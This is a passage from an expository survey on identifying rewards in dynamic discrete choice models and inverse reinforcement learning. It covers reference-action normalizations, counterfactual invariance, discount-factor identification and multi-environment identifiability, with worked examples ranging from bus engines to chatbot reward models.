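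This makes the assumption easier to defend than it appears, because the analyst only needs to know that replacing an engine is worth the same at every mileage, not how much it is worth. Invoices from the garage could support that or undermine it, for example by showing that the garage sells its less worn old engines for more. Arcidiacono and Miller call a normalization natural when it agrees with outside evidence of this kind.

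Researchers often use doing nothing as the reference action. Geng and colleagues studied how 11 airlines chose among 1,770 routes between American cities, and assumed that staying out of a route brings a reward of zero. The five routes with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub, which is plausible. But zero may be wrong, because an airline that stays out of a route can lose connecting passengers when a rival enters. Staying out may therefore be worth less on routes with more competition.

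### Known averages and state-only rewards

The known value can be an average over several actions instead of the reward of one. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) assume that the analyst knows the average reward in each state under some reference policy, a rule that gives each action a fixed probability. If the rule always picks the same action, this is the usual assumption that the reward of a reference action is known. If it picks all actions equally often and the average is zero, this is the normalization in the fourth row of the table.

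Their version still requires S known numbers, but the analyst can measure them. Suppose a garage decides by coin toss whether to replace some of its engines, and records how good each month was. The average record at each mileage could replace the assumed zero. The noise scale sets the units of the rewards, so a score from 1 to 10 would first need converting to those units.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to avoid a reference action altogether. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues developed, a classifier learns to tell an expert's moves from those of a machine that is learning to imitate the expert. The classifier scores each move by

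g(s) + β h(s′) − h(s).

Ideally, g ends up as the reward and h captures the shaping. If the machine imitates the expert so well that the classifier can only guess, the score equals log π(a | s). As Kang points out, the Hotz-Miller inversion starts from the same information. The reward can be recovered only from how the score splits into g and h.

Kang shows that the split is unique if the true reward depends only on the state, each action leads to one certain next state, the possible moves link the states closely enough, and training reaches its exact optimum. The engine example violates the second condition, because a low-mileage engine that the mechanic keeps may have low or high mileage next month. The score contains h for the mileage that occurs, but log π(a | s) is the same in both cases. The score can equal log π(a | s) in both cases only if h(low) equals h(high), and then h cannot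 represent the difference in value between the two states.

When transitions are deterministic, the links between states determine h up to a constant. If two actions in one state lead to different next states, any error in h must be the same at both next states. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, the error is the same everywhere, so g is also correct up to a constant.

A state-only reward is a much stronger assumption than a reference action, and choice data can reject it. If keeping and replacing brought the same immediate reward, the mechanic's habit of keeping low-mileage engines would imply that high mileage is the better state by 2.6 units, while the nearly even split at high mileage would imply that the two states are about equally good. No state-only reward can satisfy both conditions. The assumption may suit a robot that only has to reach a certain place, but not decisions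 in which the action itself requires money or effort.

Geng and colleagues ran simulations in which rewards depended on actions and next states were uncertain. Their reference-action method recovered the rewards more accurately than the adversarial method did, but they had set the reference action's reward to zero in the simulations, as their method assumes. They acknowledge that the method may fail where this assumption is false.

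### When an arbitrary reference value is enough

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, argue that fixing the reward of an arbitrary reference action at an arbitrary value is justified when the aim is to find some reward compatible with the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust call the assumption that the reference reward is known "far from innocuous". They write that if the assumed value is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even if the model fits perfectly, and predictions about a changed environment may fail.

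These statements are consistent because they concern different uses. Kang and colleagues say that economists need the exact reward, while inverse reinforcement learning needs only a compatible one. An engineer who wants a machine to act as the mechanic does in the same garage can use any row of the table. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the log-probability row is also enough to compare other maintenance policies there if the transitions and discount factor stay the same.

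But an engineer with such a limited aim could simply copy the mechanic's choice probabilities. Kang and colleagues describe this as an easier problem because it doesn't involve Bellman's equation. An arbitrary reference value is therefore easiest to justify when inferring a reward is least useful. If the learned reward is supposed to represent what people value, the assumed reference rewards have to match the true ones, at least up to a common constant.

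### Quitting a serialized story

The most credible reference action is probably quitting. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues model readers of serialized fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. Lee and colleagues assume that quitting gives zero reward and leads to a final state with no further value. They use neural networks to account for the text of each episode, and they allow readers to differ in ways not recorded in the data.

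With such an exit, the second step of the inversion becomes very simple. Leaving has a total value of zero, so the value of having reached a given point in the story is −log(probability of leaving there). Suppose 10 percent of readers quit after episode 7, 40 percent of the rest after episode 8, and 5 percent of those remaining after episode 9. If all readers have the same tastes, the values at these three points are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00. With a discount factor of 0.9 per episode, the immediate rewards are

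episode 8: log(0.9/0.1) − 0.9 × 0.92 = 1.37,

episode 9: log(0.6/0.4) − 0.9 × 3.00 = −2.29.

Most readers who finish episode 8 go on to episode 9, but in the model, the estimated reward from reading episode 9 itself is negative, and they read it for the sake of what comes later. Separating an episode's own reward from the value of what follows matters for pricing. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that making weaker episodes free keeps readers going and can increase later purchases, while charging for the most engaging episodes raises revenue.

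Identifying the reward here depends mostly on the exit option. Kang argues that when an adversarial method has a reference action of this kind, the reward is identified by the same logic as in the older econometric approach, but only if the next state is certain. The next state is roughly certain in a story whose episodes come in a fixed order, although readers don't know what the next episode contains.

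Leaving may not be worth the same after every episode. If episode 8 ends on a cliffhanger, quitting there may be unpleasant. Suppose it is worth −1. The true reward of reading episode 8 is then 2.27 and that of episode 9 is −3.29, so the assumption of zero underestimates the first by 0.9 and overestimates the second by 1. Leaving may also not be final, since readers may come back a month later. Both objections are specific enough for a researcher to investigate, for example by asking people who quit.

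### Doing nothing with an assistant

Chatbot users can also leave at any time, but leaving is a worse reference action for a chatbot than for a story. A reader who abandons a story has usually lost interest in it, while a user who leaves a chatbot may have got what she came for. Suppose 80 percent of users leave after a correct answer because they are satisfied, and 80 percent leave after a useless one because they have given up. A developer who sets the reward of leaving to zero in both cases will calculate a value of −log(0.8), or 0.22, for both states and conclude that correct and useless answers leave people equally well off.

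The developer could ask a random sample of departing users how much the conversation helped, and use the average for each kind of conversation in place of zero. This applies the assumption that van der Laan and colleagues propose, but with measured values. It would probably be more credible than any fixed value, but much of the information about what users value would then come from the ratings.

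A developer who infers a reward from transcripts in which skilled people play the assistant might use refusal as the reference action. Assuming that a refusal is always worth zero would be a mistake, because its value depends on the request. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is a good response, refusing to give a soup recipe is unhelpful, and refusing to tell someone what to do about an overdose could be fatal. Wang and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty because they used canned refusals as references only for judging harmlessness.

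In a long conversation, the error also spreads to other actions. Suppose refusing a vague request at once is worth 0, but refusing after the user has answered a clarifying question is worth −1, because the question wasted her time. If the developer sets both rewards to 0, the inferred reward of asking a clarifying question will be 0.9 too low. The probability of refusing the soup recipe would also be very hard to estimate, because skilled people would almost never refuse it.

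Silence is even harder to use, because people playing the assistant would hardly ever return an empty response, and its value would vary as much as a refusal's. A language model does have one action that resembles quitting a story, which is to produce a marker that ends the response. It can do this after any word, and the developer can read the marker's exact probability each time. But ending a response after "Take two tablets every" is far worse than ending it after the full instructions. The reward of stopping depends almost entirely on what the model has already written, so setting it to zero everywhere would assume away much of what the developer wants to learn.

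### Advantage mistaken for reward

People can also mix immediate and future value when they judge behaviour. Developers who train robots often show people two short clips and ask which is better. The usual training method assumes people prefer the clip in which the robot collects more reward. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge by regret instead, which is how far the robot's decisions fall short of the best ones available. In their experiment with a simple delivery game, regret predicted people's preferences better than collected reward did.

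In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024), Knox and colleagues examine what a training method learns if it assumes people judge by reward when they in fact judge by regret. It learns approximately the *advantage* of each action, which is its total value minus the total value of the best action in that state. In the original engine example without noise, keeping a high-mileage engine has a total value of 4.08 and replacing it has 4.31, so their advantages are −0.23 and 0. A person judging by regret prefers the clip in which the mechanic replaces the engine. The developer would conclude that replacement brings the higher immediate reward, although it brings 0.7 less.

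The advantage equals r(s, a) + β E[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s), so it is another shaped version of the reward. The log-probability reward is the corresponding quantity for an agent with Gumbel noise. This explains why mistaking the advantage for a reward often does little damage in practice. Knox and colleagues find that training on it this way works reasonably well, provided the method handles the end of a task correctly. If every step's reward is 0.1 too high, for example, a robot can raise its total by wandering around instead of finishing.

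The advantage is a misleading measure of what people value, though, because the best action in every state has an advantage of zero, however good or bad the state is. Running a low-mileage engine and paying to replace a worn one therefore have the same advantage, although their rewards are 1 and −0.5.

Annotators who compare chatbot responses may also be judging how the conversation will go afterward. If they prefer a clarifying question because it will probably lead to a better answer later, the reward model will score the question as valuable in itself. An assistant would then still be rewarded for asking when it could look up the missing detail on its own.

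## Which predictions survive a wrong normalization

The mistake about clarifying questions matters only when something changes, for example when the assistant gains a search tool. A smaller example shows why.

Suppose a woman chooses every evening between exercise and television. She enjoys both equally at the time, but exercise brings a benefit worth 1 the next day, which she discounts by a factor of 0.9. With Gumbel noise, the log-odds of choosing exercise are 0.9, so she exercises 71 percent of the time. A second reward, in which exercise gives 0.9 more pleasure than television at the time and no benefit the next day, fits her choices just as well.

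Suppose she then develops a condition that removes the later benefit of exercise. The true reward predicts that she will exercise 50 percent of the time, but the second reward still predicts 71 percent.

But the two rewards give the same prediction for some changes. Suppose exercise still works, but anyone who exercises has to pay a fee worth 1 the next day. The fee cancels the later benefit under the true reward, and its discounted value of 0.9 cancels the immediate pleasure under the second reward, so both predict 50 percent. If a change instead halves the later benefit, the true reward predicts 61 percent and the second reward again predicts 71 percent.

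In economics, a counterfactual is a prediction about conditions that differ from those in the data. Training a system on a learned reward also relies on counterfactuals, because the trained system will produce outputs and encounter situations that the data do not contain. The developer therefore needs to know which predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data.

### When equivalent rewards agree

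Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive an exact condition. Take two actions, a and a reference action j. Let r_a and r_j be lists of their rewards, with one entry per state, and let F_a and F_j be the matrices of transition probabilities under each action. All the rewards that fit the choices satisfy

r_a = A r_j + c, where A = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_j)⁻¹.

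Here I is the identity matrix, and the analyst can calculate the list c from the choice probabilities and transitions. If the assumed reference rewards are wrong by d, the rewards inferred for action a are wrong by A d.

Now suppose a change multiplies the two lists of rewards by matrices H_a and H_j, adds any amounts fixed in advance, and turns A into Ã by altering the transitions. All the rewards that fit the old choices predict the same new behaviour if and only if

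H_a A = Ã H_j.

The left side is the effect of an error in the reference rewards on the new rewards of action a. The right side is the effect needed to cancel the error in the new reference rewards. With more than two actions, a similar condition must hold for each action other than j. The analyst can check these conditions without knowing the true reward, because A depends only on the discount factor and the transitions.

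The next-day fee passes the test because it only adds a fixed amount, so both H matrices are the identity and A stays the same. The table lists other common cases.

| Change | Do equivalent rewards predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Add amounts fixed in advance to any rewards | Yes |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Yes |
| Remove an option without changing where the others lead | Yes |
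| Multiply some rewards but not others | Only in special cases |
| Give one group another group's reward for a single action | No |
| Give one group another group's rewards for all actions | Yes if both groups face the same transitions, otherwise rarely |
| Add an option | Only if its rewards and transitions are suitable combinations of existing ones |
| Change the transitions or the discount factor | Only if A stays the same |

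Predicting welfare is harder than predicting behaviour. If every reward doubles, equivalent reward functions give the same prediction of what people will do but different predictions of how much better off they will be, because the gain depends on the rewards' original level, which is unknown. If the change instead adds amounts fixed in advance, they give the same predictions of both.

In the engine example, suppose a new lubricant changes the transitions so that every low-mileage engine stays at low mileage. Keeping and replacing such an engine then lead to the same state, so only their immediate rewards matter. The true gap between those rewards is 1.5, and the mechanic's monthly probability of replacing a low-mileage engine falls from 24 to 18 percent. An analyst who had assumed that keeping an engine is always worth zero would use a gap of 0.85 and predict a rise to 30 percent. With the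 log-probability reward, the prediction would stay at 24 percent. An analyst who had assumed that replacing an engine is always worth zero would correctly predict 18 percent, because that assumption is wrong by the same amount in every state.

Rust used his bus-engine model to predict how often the garage would replace engines at different replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the garage's choices alone do not determine the answer if the cost rises by a percentage. Rust's answer also depends on his assumptions that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage and that running a new engine costs nothing.

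### Entry subsidies and fertilizer taxes

Kalouptsidi and colleagues measured how large such errors can be by simulating a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The firm pays an entry cost, then a fixed cost in each later period it operates, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Its profits before these costs depend on whether demand is high, medium or low. Researchers rarely observe all three amounts, so they usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

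With a discount factor of 0.95, taking 1 off the scrap value does not change behaviour if the analyst also takes 0.95 off the entry cost and adds 0.05 to the fixed cost. Setting the scrap value to zero therefore turns an entry cost of 9 into a payment of 0.5 to the entrant. The table compares a subsidy of 0.9 with a subsidy of 10 percent of the entry cost, which are worth the same under the true costs.

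| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entry when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Same, with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Same, with a 10 percent subsidy | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value from the 10 percent subsidy | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

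In the model with no scrap value, the cost is negative, so a subsidy of ten percent of that cost acts as a small tax and the model predicts less entry. In the model with no fixed cost, the subsidy is worth 11.35, and the model predicts that the firm will enter almost every time. All three models fit the original behaviour exactly, so testing them on held-out choices could not have revealed the problem.

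Some changes in transitions are safe because they affect only things the analyst has measured. When the researchers made all three levels of demand equally likely in every period, each model predicted that the chance of entry when demand had been low would rise from 73 to 87 percent. The unknown costs did not affect this prediction because the profits at each level of demand were known. In a similar model of entry and exit, Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki (2014) changed the transitions of a state on which the unknown costs depend, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues report that the normalized model gave predictions in the wrong direction.

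The same problem appears in real data on American farmland. In Scott's 2013 model, landowners decide every year whether to plant crops. His version assumes that leaving land unplanted has no cost or benefit beyond the observed returns, however long it has been unplanted. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared this with a version that doesn't need the assumption because it uses land resale prices to measure the value of owning a field.

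Both versions give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so a lasting 10 percent rise in crop returns would expand cropland by roughly 6 percent. Their predictions differ for a change designed to resemble a fertilizer tax. Resting a field for a year restores nutrients and saves fertilizer, so the researchers raised the cost of planting an unrested field by a tenth of the estimated benefit of rest.

In Scott's version, planting costs an average of 722 dollars per acre on land that had crops the year before and 2,584 dollars after a year's rest. Rest therefore seems to raise the cost of planting, the supposed tax becomes a subsidy of 186 dollars, and predicted cropland rises by 32 percent. With resale prices, the costs are 1,229 and 1,119 dollars, and predicted cropland falls by 16 percent.

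The resale-price version is open to doubt because it assumes that a field's price equals its value to the owner, and because the confidence intervals for its two planting costs overlap heavily. But a statistical test using these prices rejected the assumption that leaving land unplanted is worth zero whatever the land's history.

Chou (2016), in *Identification and Linear Estimation of General Dynamic Programming Discrete Choice Models*, reports a similar disagreement between predictions about married women's paid work. He asked what would happen if their husbands' incomes grew more slowly. A model that set the utility of staying at home to zero in every state predicted almost no change. A model without that assumption predicted that fewer women with below-median work experience would take paid work. Staying at home probably isn't worth the same at every level of household income, so the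 first prediction is hard to trust.

### Matching the data to the use

An analyst can avoid choosing a normalization by estimating only quantities that are the same under all equivalent rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues do this by using the log-probability of each action in place of its reward. They can compare policies in an unchanged environment, and they can also predict how people would behave and how much value they would lose if a platform removed an option or a clinic offered fewer treatments. Their correction for errors in the estimated choice probabilities and transitions gives valid confidence intervals even when those estimates come from flexible machine-learning methods.

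The stand-in generally gives wrong predictions when the transitions or the discount factor change, as in the lubricant example, and more data would then only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to check whether a data source is enough for a given use. They treat the data source f and the use g as functions of the reward, and write f ≤ g if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result in the use. If f is the woman's choice probabilities in the exercise example, then f ≤ g holds when g is the best policy in her present circumstances. It fails when g is her behaviour after exercise stops bringing benefits, because the two rewards give the same f but different predictions of that behaviour.

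Skalse and colleagues arrange data sources and uses in a diagram, with an arrow from f to g when f ≤ g. To check whether a data source is good enough for an intended use, a developer looks for a path of arrows from the source to the use. If no path leads in either direction between two data sources, each contains information that the other lacks, and combining them reduces the ambiguity.

Perfectly consistent comparisons of outcomes are not always enough to find the best policy. They reveal the order of three outcomes but not whether the middle one is better than a coin toss between the best and the worst. Noisy comparisons can reveal this, but Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the inference depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

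In theory, asking people to compare short fragments of behaviour could remove even the ambiguity between present and future rewards. If people judged single steps only by their immediate reward, the woman's comparisons would show that she enjoys exercise and television equally. But Knox and colleagues' delivery-game experiment suggests that people often judge by regret instead, in which case her comparisons would also reflect the later benefit.

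The diagram assumes that the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues also prove that when the reward depends on which state comes next, a change in transitions can leave it almost unconstrained. Suppose exercise leads equally often to fitness and injury, and its average reward is 0. Rewards of 1 for fitness and −1 for injury fit the woman's choices, but so do 100 and −100, or −1 and 1, which we can rule out by common sense but not from her choices. If a coach reduces the chance of injury to 10 percent, the average reward becomes 0.8, 80 or −0.8, respectively.

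### When the behaviour model is wrong

These results assume that the analyst has the right model of how rewards lead to choices. If the model is wrong, the true reward may not be among those that fit, in which case no choice of reference action can recover it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the analyst's model of behaviour is wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Shaping and changes of unit don't affect this distance. A behaviour model is robust to a particular departure from it if every reward the analyst might then infer lies within a chosen distance of the true one. They conclude that a very mild departure can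 cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

This can happen when two options are nearly tied. Suppose the woman slightly prefers exercise and would choose it 50.5 percent of the time, but a habit of switching on the television lowers this to 49.5 percent. An analyst who ignores the habit will infer that she prefers television, an error of 1 on this scale. But always watching television would leave her only 0.02 worse off per evening. Because the scale does not depend on units, the error would also be 1 if the reversal left her much worse off.

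Errors can also be small. In the engine example, suppose the analyst knows that replacement is worth −0.5 but uses a discount factor of 0.8 when the mechanic's is 0.9. The estimated rewards for keeping an engine become 0.96 and 0.13 instead of 1 and 0.2. The theorems show that an approximately correct behaviour model does not guarantee an approximately correct reward, but they don't show how large a typical error is.

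Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite some experimental evidence from Chan and colleagues (2021) that wrong behaviour models can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the models became more accurate, so improving a model is worthwhile even if it will never be perfect.

### Training as a counterfactual

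Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order if the transitions and discount factor stay the same. Training a system to act differently from the people in the data is therefore not a problem in itself. But a chatbot's environment includes its users, and the data show how people responded to earlier models or to human writers. Users may reply differently to a system they trust more, and the new system may have tools that earlier ones lacked. Either change would alter the transitions, and equivalent rewards usually favor different policies after such changes.

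Suppose a clarifying question is like exercise, in that asking is no better in itself than answering immediately but leads to an improvement worth 1 on the next turn. A learned reward could fit perfectly while assigning a value of 0.9 to the question itself. If a search tool then makes the later answer equally good either way, the true gap between asking and answering falls to 0, but the learned gap stays at 0.9.

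Even in single exchanges where the future doesn't matter, a trained model may give answers unlike any that annotators compared, which amounts to adding an option. Economists who predict demand for a new product need its attributes to combine those of products already on the market. Similarly, comparisons that show how people value accuracy and brevity may predict the appeal of an answer that combines the two in new proportions. But if none of the compared answers were flattering, we can't learn from the comparisons how people value flattery. The reward model will still score a flattering answer, but that score is an extrapolation.

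Skalse and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the data contain no information about the reward of transitions that people could never reach. In a softmax model, every available action has some chance of occurring, so unlimited data would cover all of them, but real datasets are much smaller. If the starting model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, a dataset of 50,000 pairs of answers has only about a 10 percent chance of including one.

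The KL penalty helps here by discouraging shifts of probability towards answers that the starting model rarely gives. Suppose the reward model overrates that one-in-a-million answer by 10 units compared with all the others, which are equally good. Without a penalty, training would make the model give it every time. With a penalty weight τ of 2, its probability rises to only 0.015 percent, but it reaches 2.2 percent when τ is 1 and 99.8 percent when τ is 0.5. The penalty therefore protects against extrapolation only if it is strong enough relative to the error. It works best when the comparisons came from the starting model, because the data then cover the answers that model gives often.

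The penalty cannot correct the reward for clarifying questions, because both asking and answering are common. Suppose the starting model asks half the time. Once the model has the search tool, training on the true reward would keep that rate at 50 percent. Training on the learned reward would raise it to 61 percent with τ at 2, 71 percent with τ at 1, and 86 percent with τ at 0.5. A stronger penalty reduces the error, but weakens the effect of correct rewards equally.

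Keeping a model close to its starting point can preserve an outdated habit. Suppose the starting model learned from people who asked 71 percent of the time when asking still helped. After training on the true reward, the model would still ask 71 percent of the time, because the reward gap between asking and not asking is now 0, so the reward doesn't move it from its starting rate.

Developers can reduce extrapolation by collecting new comparisons of the answers the model gives during training and refitting the reward. To separate the value of a question from the value of what follows, they would need to observe people choosing whether to ask in situations where asking improves the later answer by different amounts.

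## Variables that change the future but not present enjoyment

A researcher can separate the pleasure of an action from its later benefit by finding something that changes only the benefit. The woman who exercises 71 percent of the time has log-odds of exercising of 0.9. Suppose a new training plan doubles the later benefit of each session without changing how pleasant it is. Her log-odds should double to 1.8, a probability of 86 percent, if she had been exercising only for the later benefit, and stay at 0.9 if she had been exercising only for pleasure. A rise to 1.3 would mean that the discounted benefit had contributed 0.4 of the original 0.9 and pleasure the other 0.5.

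The assumption that the plan leaves her pleasure unchanged is an exclusion restriction. In general, the analyst assumes that

r(s1, a) = r(s2, b)

for two known combinations of state and action whose expected futures differ. In this case a and b are both exercise, and s1 and s2 are her situations before and after the new plan.

The comparison still reveals only the *discounted* benefit. A contribution of 0.9 could be a benefit of 1 with a discount factor of 0.9, or a benefit of 1.8 with a discount factor of 0.5. An assistant that gave tomorrow full weight would encourage exercise much more strongly in the second case. Choices alone cannot identify the discount factor β, because once the analyst has fixed the reference rewards, for every β there is some set of rewards that fits the choices perfectly. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor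 and Payoff Function*, note that most studies assume an annual β between 0.9 and 0.99, although several recent studies that estimated it found lower values.

### One equation for the discount factor

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) shows how much an exclusion restriction can help. Suppose subscribers to an AI assistant decide each month whether to stay or cancel for good. If they all have the same tastes and cancelling is worth zero, the value of still being a subscriber is −log(share who cancel), as with the readers of the serialized story. One month, the company announces that the price will rise the next month. The exclusion restriction is that this notice doesn't change what the assistant is worth to subscribers in the current month, when they get the same service at the old price.

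| | Ordinary month | Month of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Share who cancel this month | 10% | 17% |
| Log-odds of staying | 2.20 | 1.59 |
| Share who cancel next month | 10% | 20% |
| Value of being a subscriber next month | 2.30 | 1.61 |

The log-odds of staying equal this month's reward plus β times next month's value. This month's reward is the same in both columns, so it drops out when we subtract one column from the other:

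2.20 − 1.59 = β × (2.30 − 1.61).

Solving gives a β of 0.88 per month, which makes the reward of one month's subscription about 0.17. We can separate β from the size of the future loss because next month's cancellations measure that loss in the same units. If nobody had reacted to the notice, we would have estimated β as zero, but the reason might have been that nobody had read it.

Economists have used similar variation in real markets. Under the American drug insurance scheme Medicare Part D, patients in one study paid 25 percent of their drug costs until their total spending for the year reached 2,510 dollars, and then the full cost up to 5,726 dollars. A patient who looks ahead will cut back before reaching the threshold. The analyst assumes that a prescription is worth the same to her at two levels of past spending below the threshold. Abbring and Daljord find this assumption plausible,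 but past spending also indicates how ill someone is, and a drug may be worth more to a sicker patient.

### Why one restriction may not be enough

In the subscription example the reference action ends the decision problem. Usually it has a future of its own, and the equation becomes more complicated. Let j be the reference action, with a reward of zero in every state, and let F_a(s) be the list of probabilities of each next state after taking action a in state s. Let m be the list of −log π(j | s) over all states. If action a has the same reward in s1 and s2, then

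log-odds in s1 − log-odds in s2 = β [F_a(s1) − F_j(s1) − F_a(s2) + F_j(s2)] (I − βF_j)⁻¹ m,

where the log-odds compare action a with action j. The last part, (I − βF_j)⁻¹ m, is the list of state values from the second step of the Hotz-Miller inversion. The analyst can measure everything except β, so this is one equation in one unknown. But β appears twice, once as the weight on the future and once inside the state values, and the equation can have more than one solution.

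Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions in which the difference in log-odds is 0.04 and the equation has two solutions for β, 0.34 and 0.95. With the lower β, the person gives little weight to a fairly large difference in future value, 0.118, and with the higher β she gives a lot of weight to a small difference, 0.042. Multiplying β by the difference in future value gives 0.04 in both cases. The action's immediate reward in the two states is 0.08 with the lower β and 0.28 with the higher, and we could not determine which is right from any amount of extra data on the same choices.

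Researchers often assume that a variable that shifts the future and leaves present reward unchanged is enough to determine β. Abbring and Daljord trace part of this belief to a misreading of Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper, which proved that β has a single value under a different exclusion restriction. That restriction applies to the difference in value between two plans: taking action a now and the reference action next period, or taking the reference action both times. The difference mixes present and future rewards, so it is hard to think of a real event that would leave it unchanged. A 2016 study of where families choose to live cited the theorem for the simpler restriction on present reward, which the theorem doesn't cover.

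The common intuition is correct in some special cases. If taking the reference action for a few consecutive periods wipes out the effect of the first choice, the equation has at most as many solutions as there are periods. Replacing a bus engine or permanently cancelling a subscription does this in one period, so the equation has at most one solution. Hao and colleagues describe later work by Abbring and colleagues showing that, without such a reset, the equation has at most as many solutions as there are states.

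A second exclusion restriction can also help rule out wrong solutions. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, the solutions are 0.17 and 0.90 under one restriction and 0.07 and 0.90 under another, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But this requires very precise data. When they changed the choice probabilities by amounts too small to show in whole percentages, the solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 under the first restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 under the second, so no solution satisfied both. They recommend reporting a set of plausible values instead of a single estimate. In their illustration, the set consists of two ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

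Abbring and Daljord also criticize a widely cited 2015 paper by Hanming Fang and Yang Wang, which used similar exclusion restrictions to study people who give extra weight to the present and partly fail to foresee that they will do so again. Fang and Wang's main result was that their model is *generically* identified, meaning identified in all but a negligible set of cases. Abbring and Daljord argue that this result has no implications for the identification of the model, or even of its special case with a constant discount factor. They also doubt the practical value of generic results, because the exceptions may include the cases researchers care about. For example, in one model of how prices depend on product features, identification fails exactly in the special case that most applied work uses.

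### Rejecting the restriction, or weakening it

An exclusion restriction sometimes lets the data prove the model wrong. Suppose 25 percent of subscribers cancel in the month of the notice and 20 percent in the month after. The equation then gives a β of 1.58, which would mean that subscribers care more about next month than this one. More likely, the notice itself annoyed them.

A milder violation could not be detected from the four percentages. Suppose 17 percent cancel, as in the table, but annoyance had lowered the reward of staying that month by 0.2. The correct β is then 0.59 and the correct monthly reward is 0.83, instead of the 0.88 and 0.17 calculated earlier, so the estimated reward would be about a fifth of its true value.

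Hao and colleagues replace the assumption that two rewards are equal with assumptions about the shape of the reward function. For example, we might assume that a firm's profit rises with its productivity, or that each extra machine adds less to profit than the last. Some of these assumptions give equations for β and others give inequalities. In the subscription example, we could assume only that the notice doesn't make the current month *more* enjoyable. The 0.61 drop in the log-odds then equals 0.69β plus any annoyance from the notice, which cannot be negative, so β is at most 0.88. This is only an upper bound, but it holds even if the notice annoyed people. The calculation still assumes that cancelling is worth zero, just as Hao and colleagues' results require a known reward for the reference action.

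### The same person in two environments

So far the analyst has fixed the reference rewards in advance, but a change in the environment can make this unnecessary. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if an agent has the same reward in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, and the analyst knows β, the agent's choices in both determine the reward up to a constant. Choices by two agents who share a reward and an environment but have different known discount factors can also be enough. The agents in the paper randomize on purpose, but by Kang's equivalence proof the result also applies to people with hidden Gumbel terms.

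The bus engine shows how this works. In the original environment, the log-odds of keeping a low-mileage engine are 1.17. With the new lubricant they are 1.5, which must be the difference in immediate reward, because keeping and replacing then lead to the same state. In the original environment, keeping the engine carries an even chance of high mileage next month, so

1.17 = 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × [V(high) − V(low)],

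and high mileage is worse than low mileage by about 0.73. At high mileage, the log-odds of keeping the engine are 0.05. Adding back the discounted loss of 0.9 × 0.73 gives an immediate difference of 0.7, which is correct. We can even check the old assumption about the reference action. The replacement probabilities of 23.6 and 48.8 percent would by themselves imply a value difference of log(0.488/0.236), or 0.73, if replacement were worth the same at both mileages. The two figures agree, so it is.

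*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for checking whether two environments are "sufficiently different". Each state and action pair gives one linear equation, and with S states there are 2S unknown values, S for each environment. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2S − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires. Real environments may be much more alike than random ones, which would make the estimate more sensitive to error. In the engine example, an error of 0.02 in the difference between the two log-odds changes the estimated loss from high mileage by 0.04. If the lubricant had only cut the chance of wear from 50 to 45 percent, the same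 error would change the estimate by 0.44.

Rolland and colleagues prove that when an environment includes a variable that evolves entirely on its own, such as the weather, some rewards remain hidden however many such environments the analyst observes. A commuter cannot stop the rain, so adding any fixed amount to her reward on every rainy day would not change her choices. Her choices can reveal whether she prefers the bus to cycling in the rain, but not how much she dislikes the rain itself.

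Inferred rewards may still predict behaviour correctly when the true reward is not identified. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards inferred from two environments predict behaviour correctly in a third exactly when observing the third would not have narrowed the possible rewards any further. In a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent around, the reward was never identified, but after observing four agents under different wind patterns, the researchers could train an agent to act optimally under a new pattern. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues (2024) extend this work by showing that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

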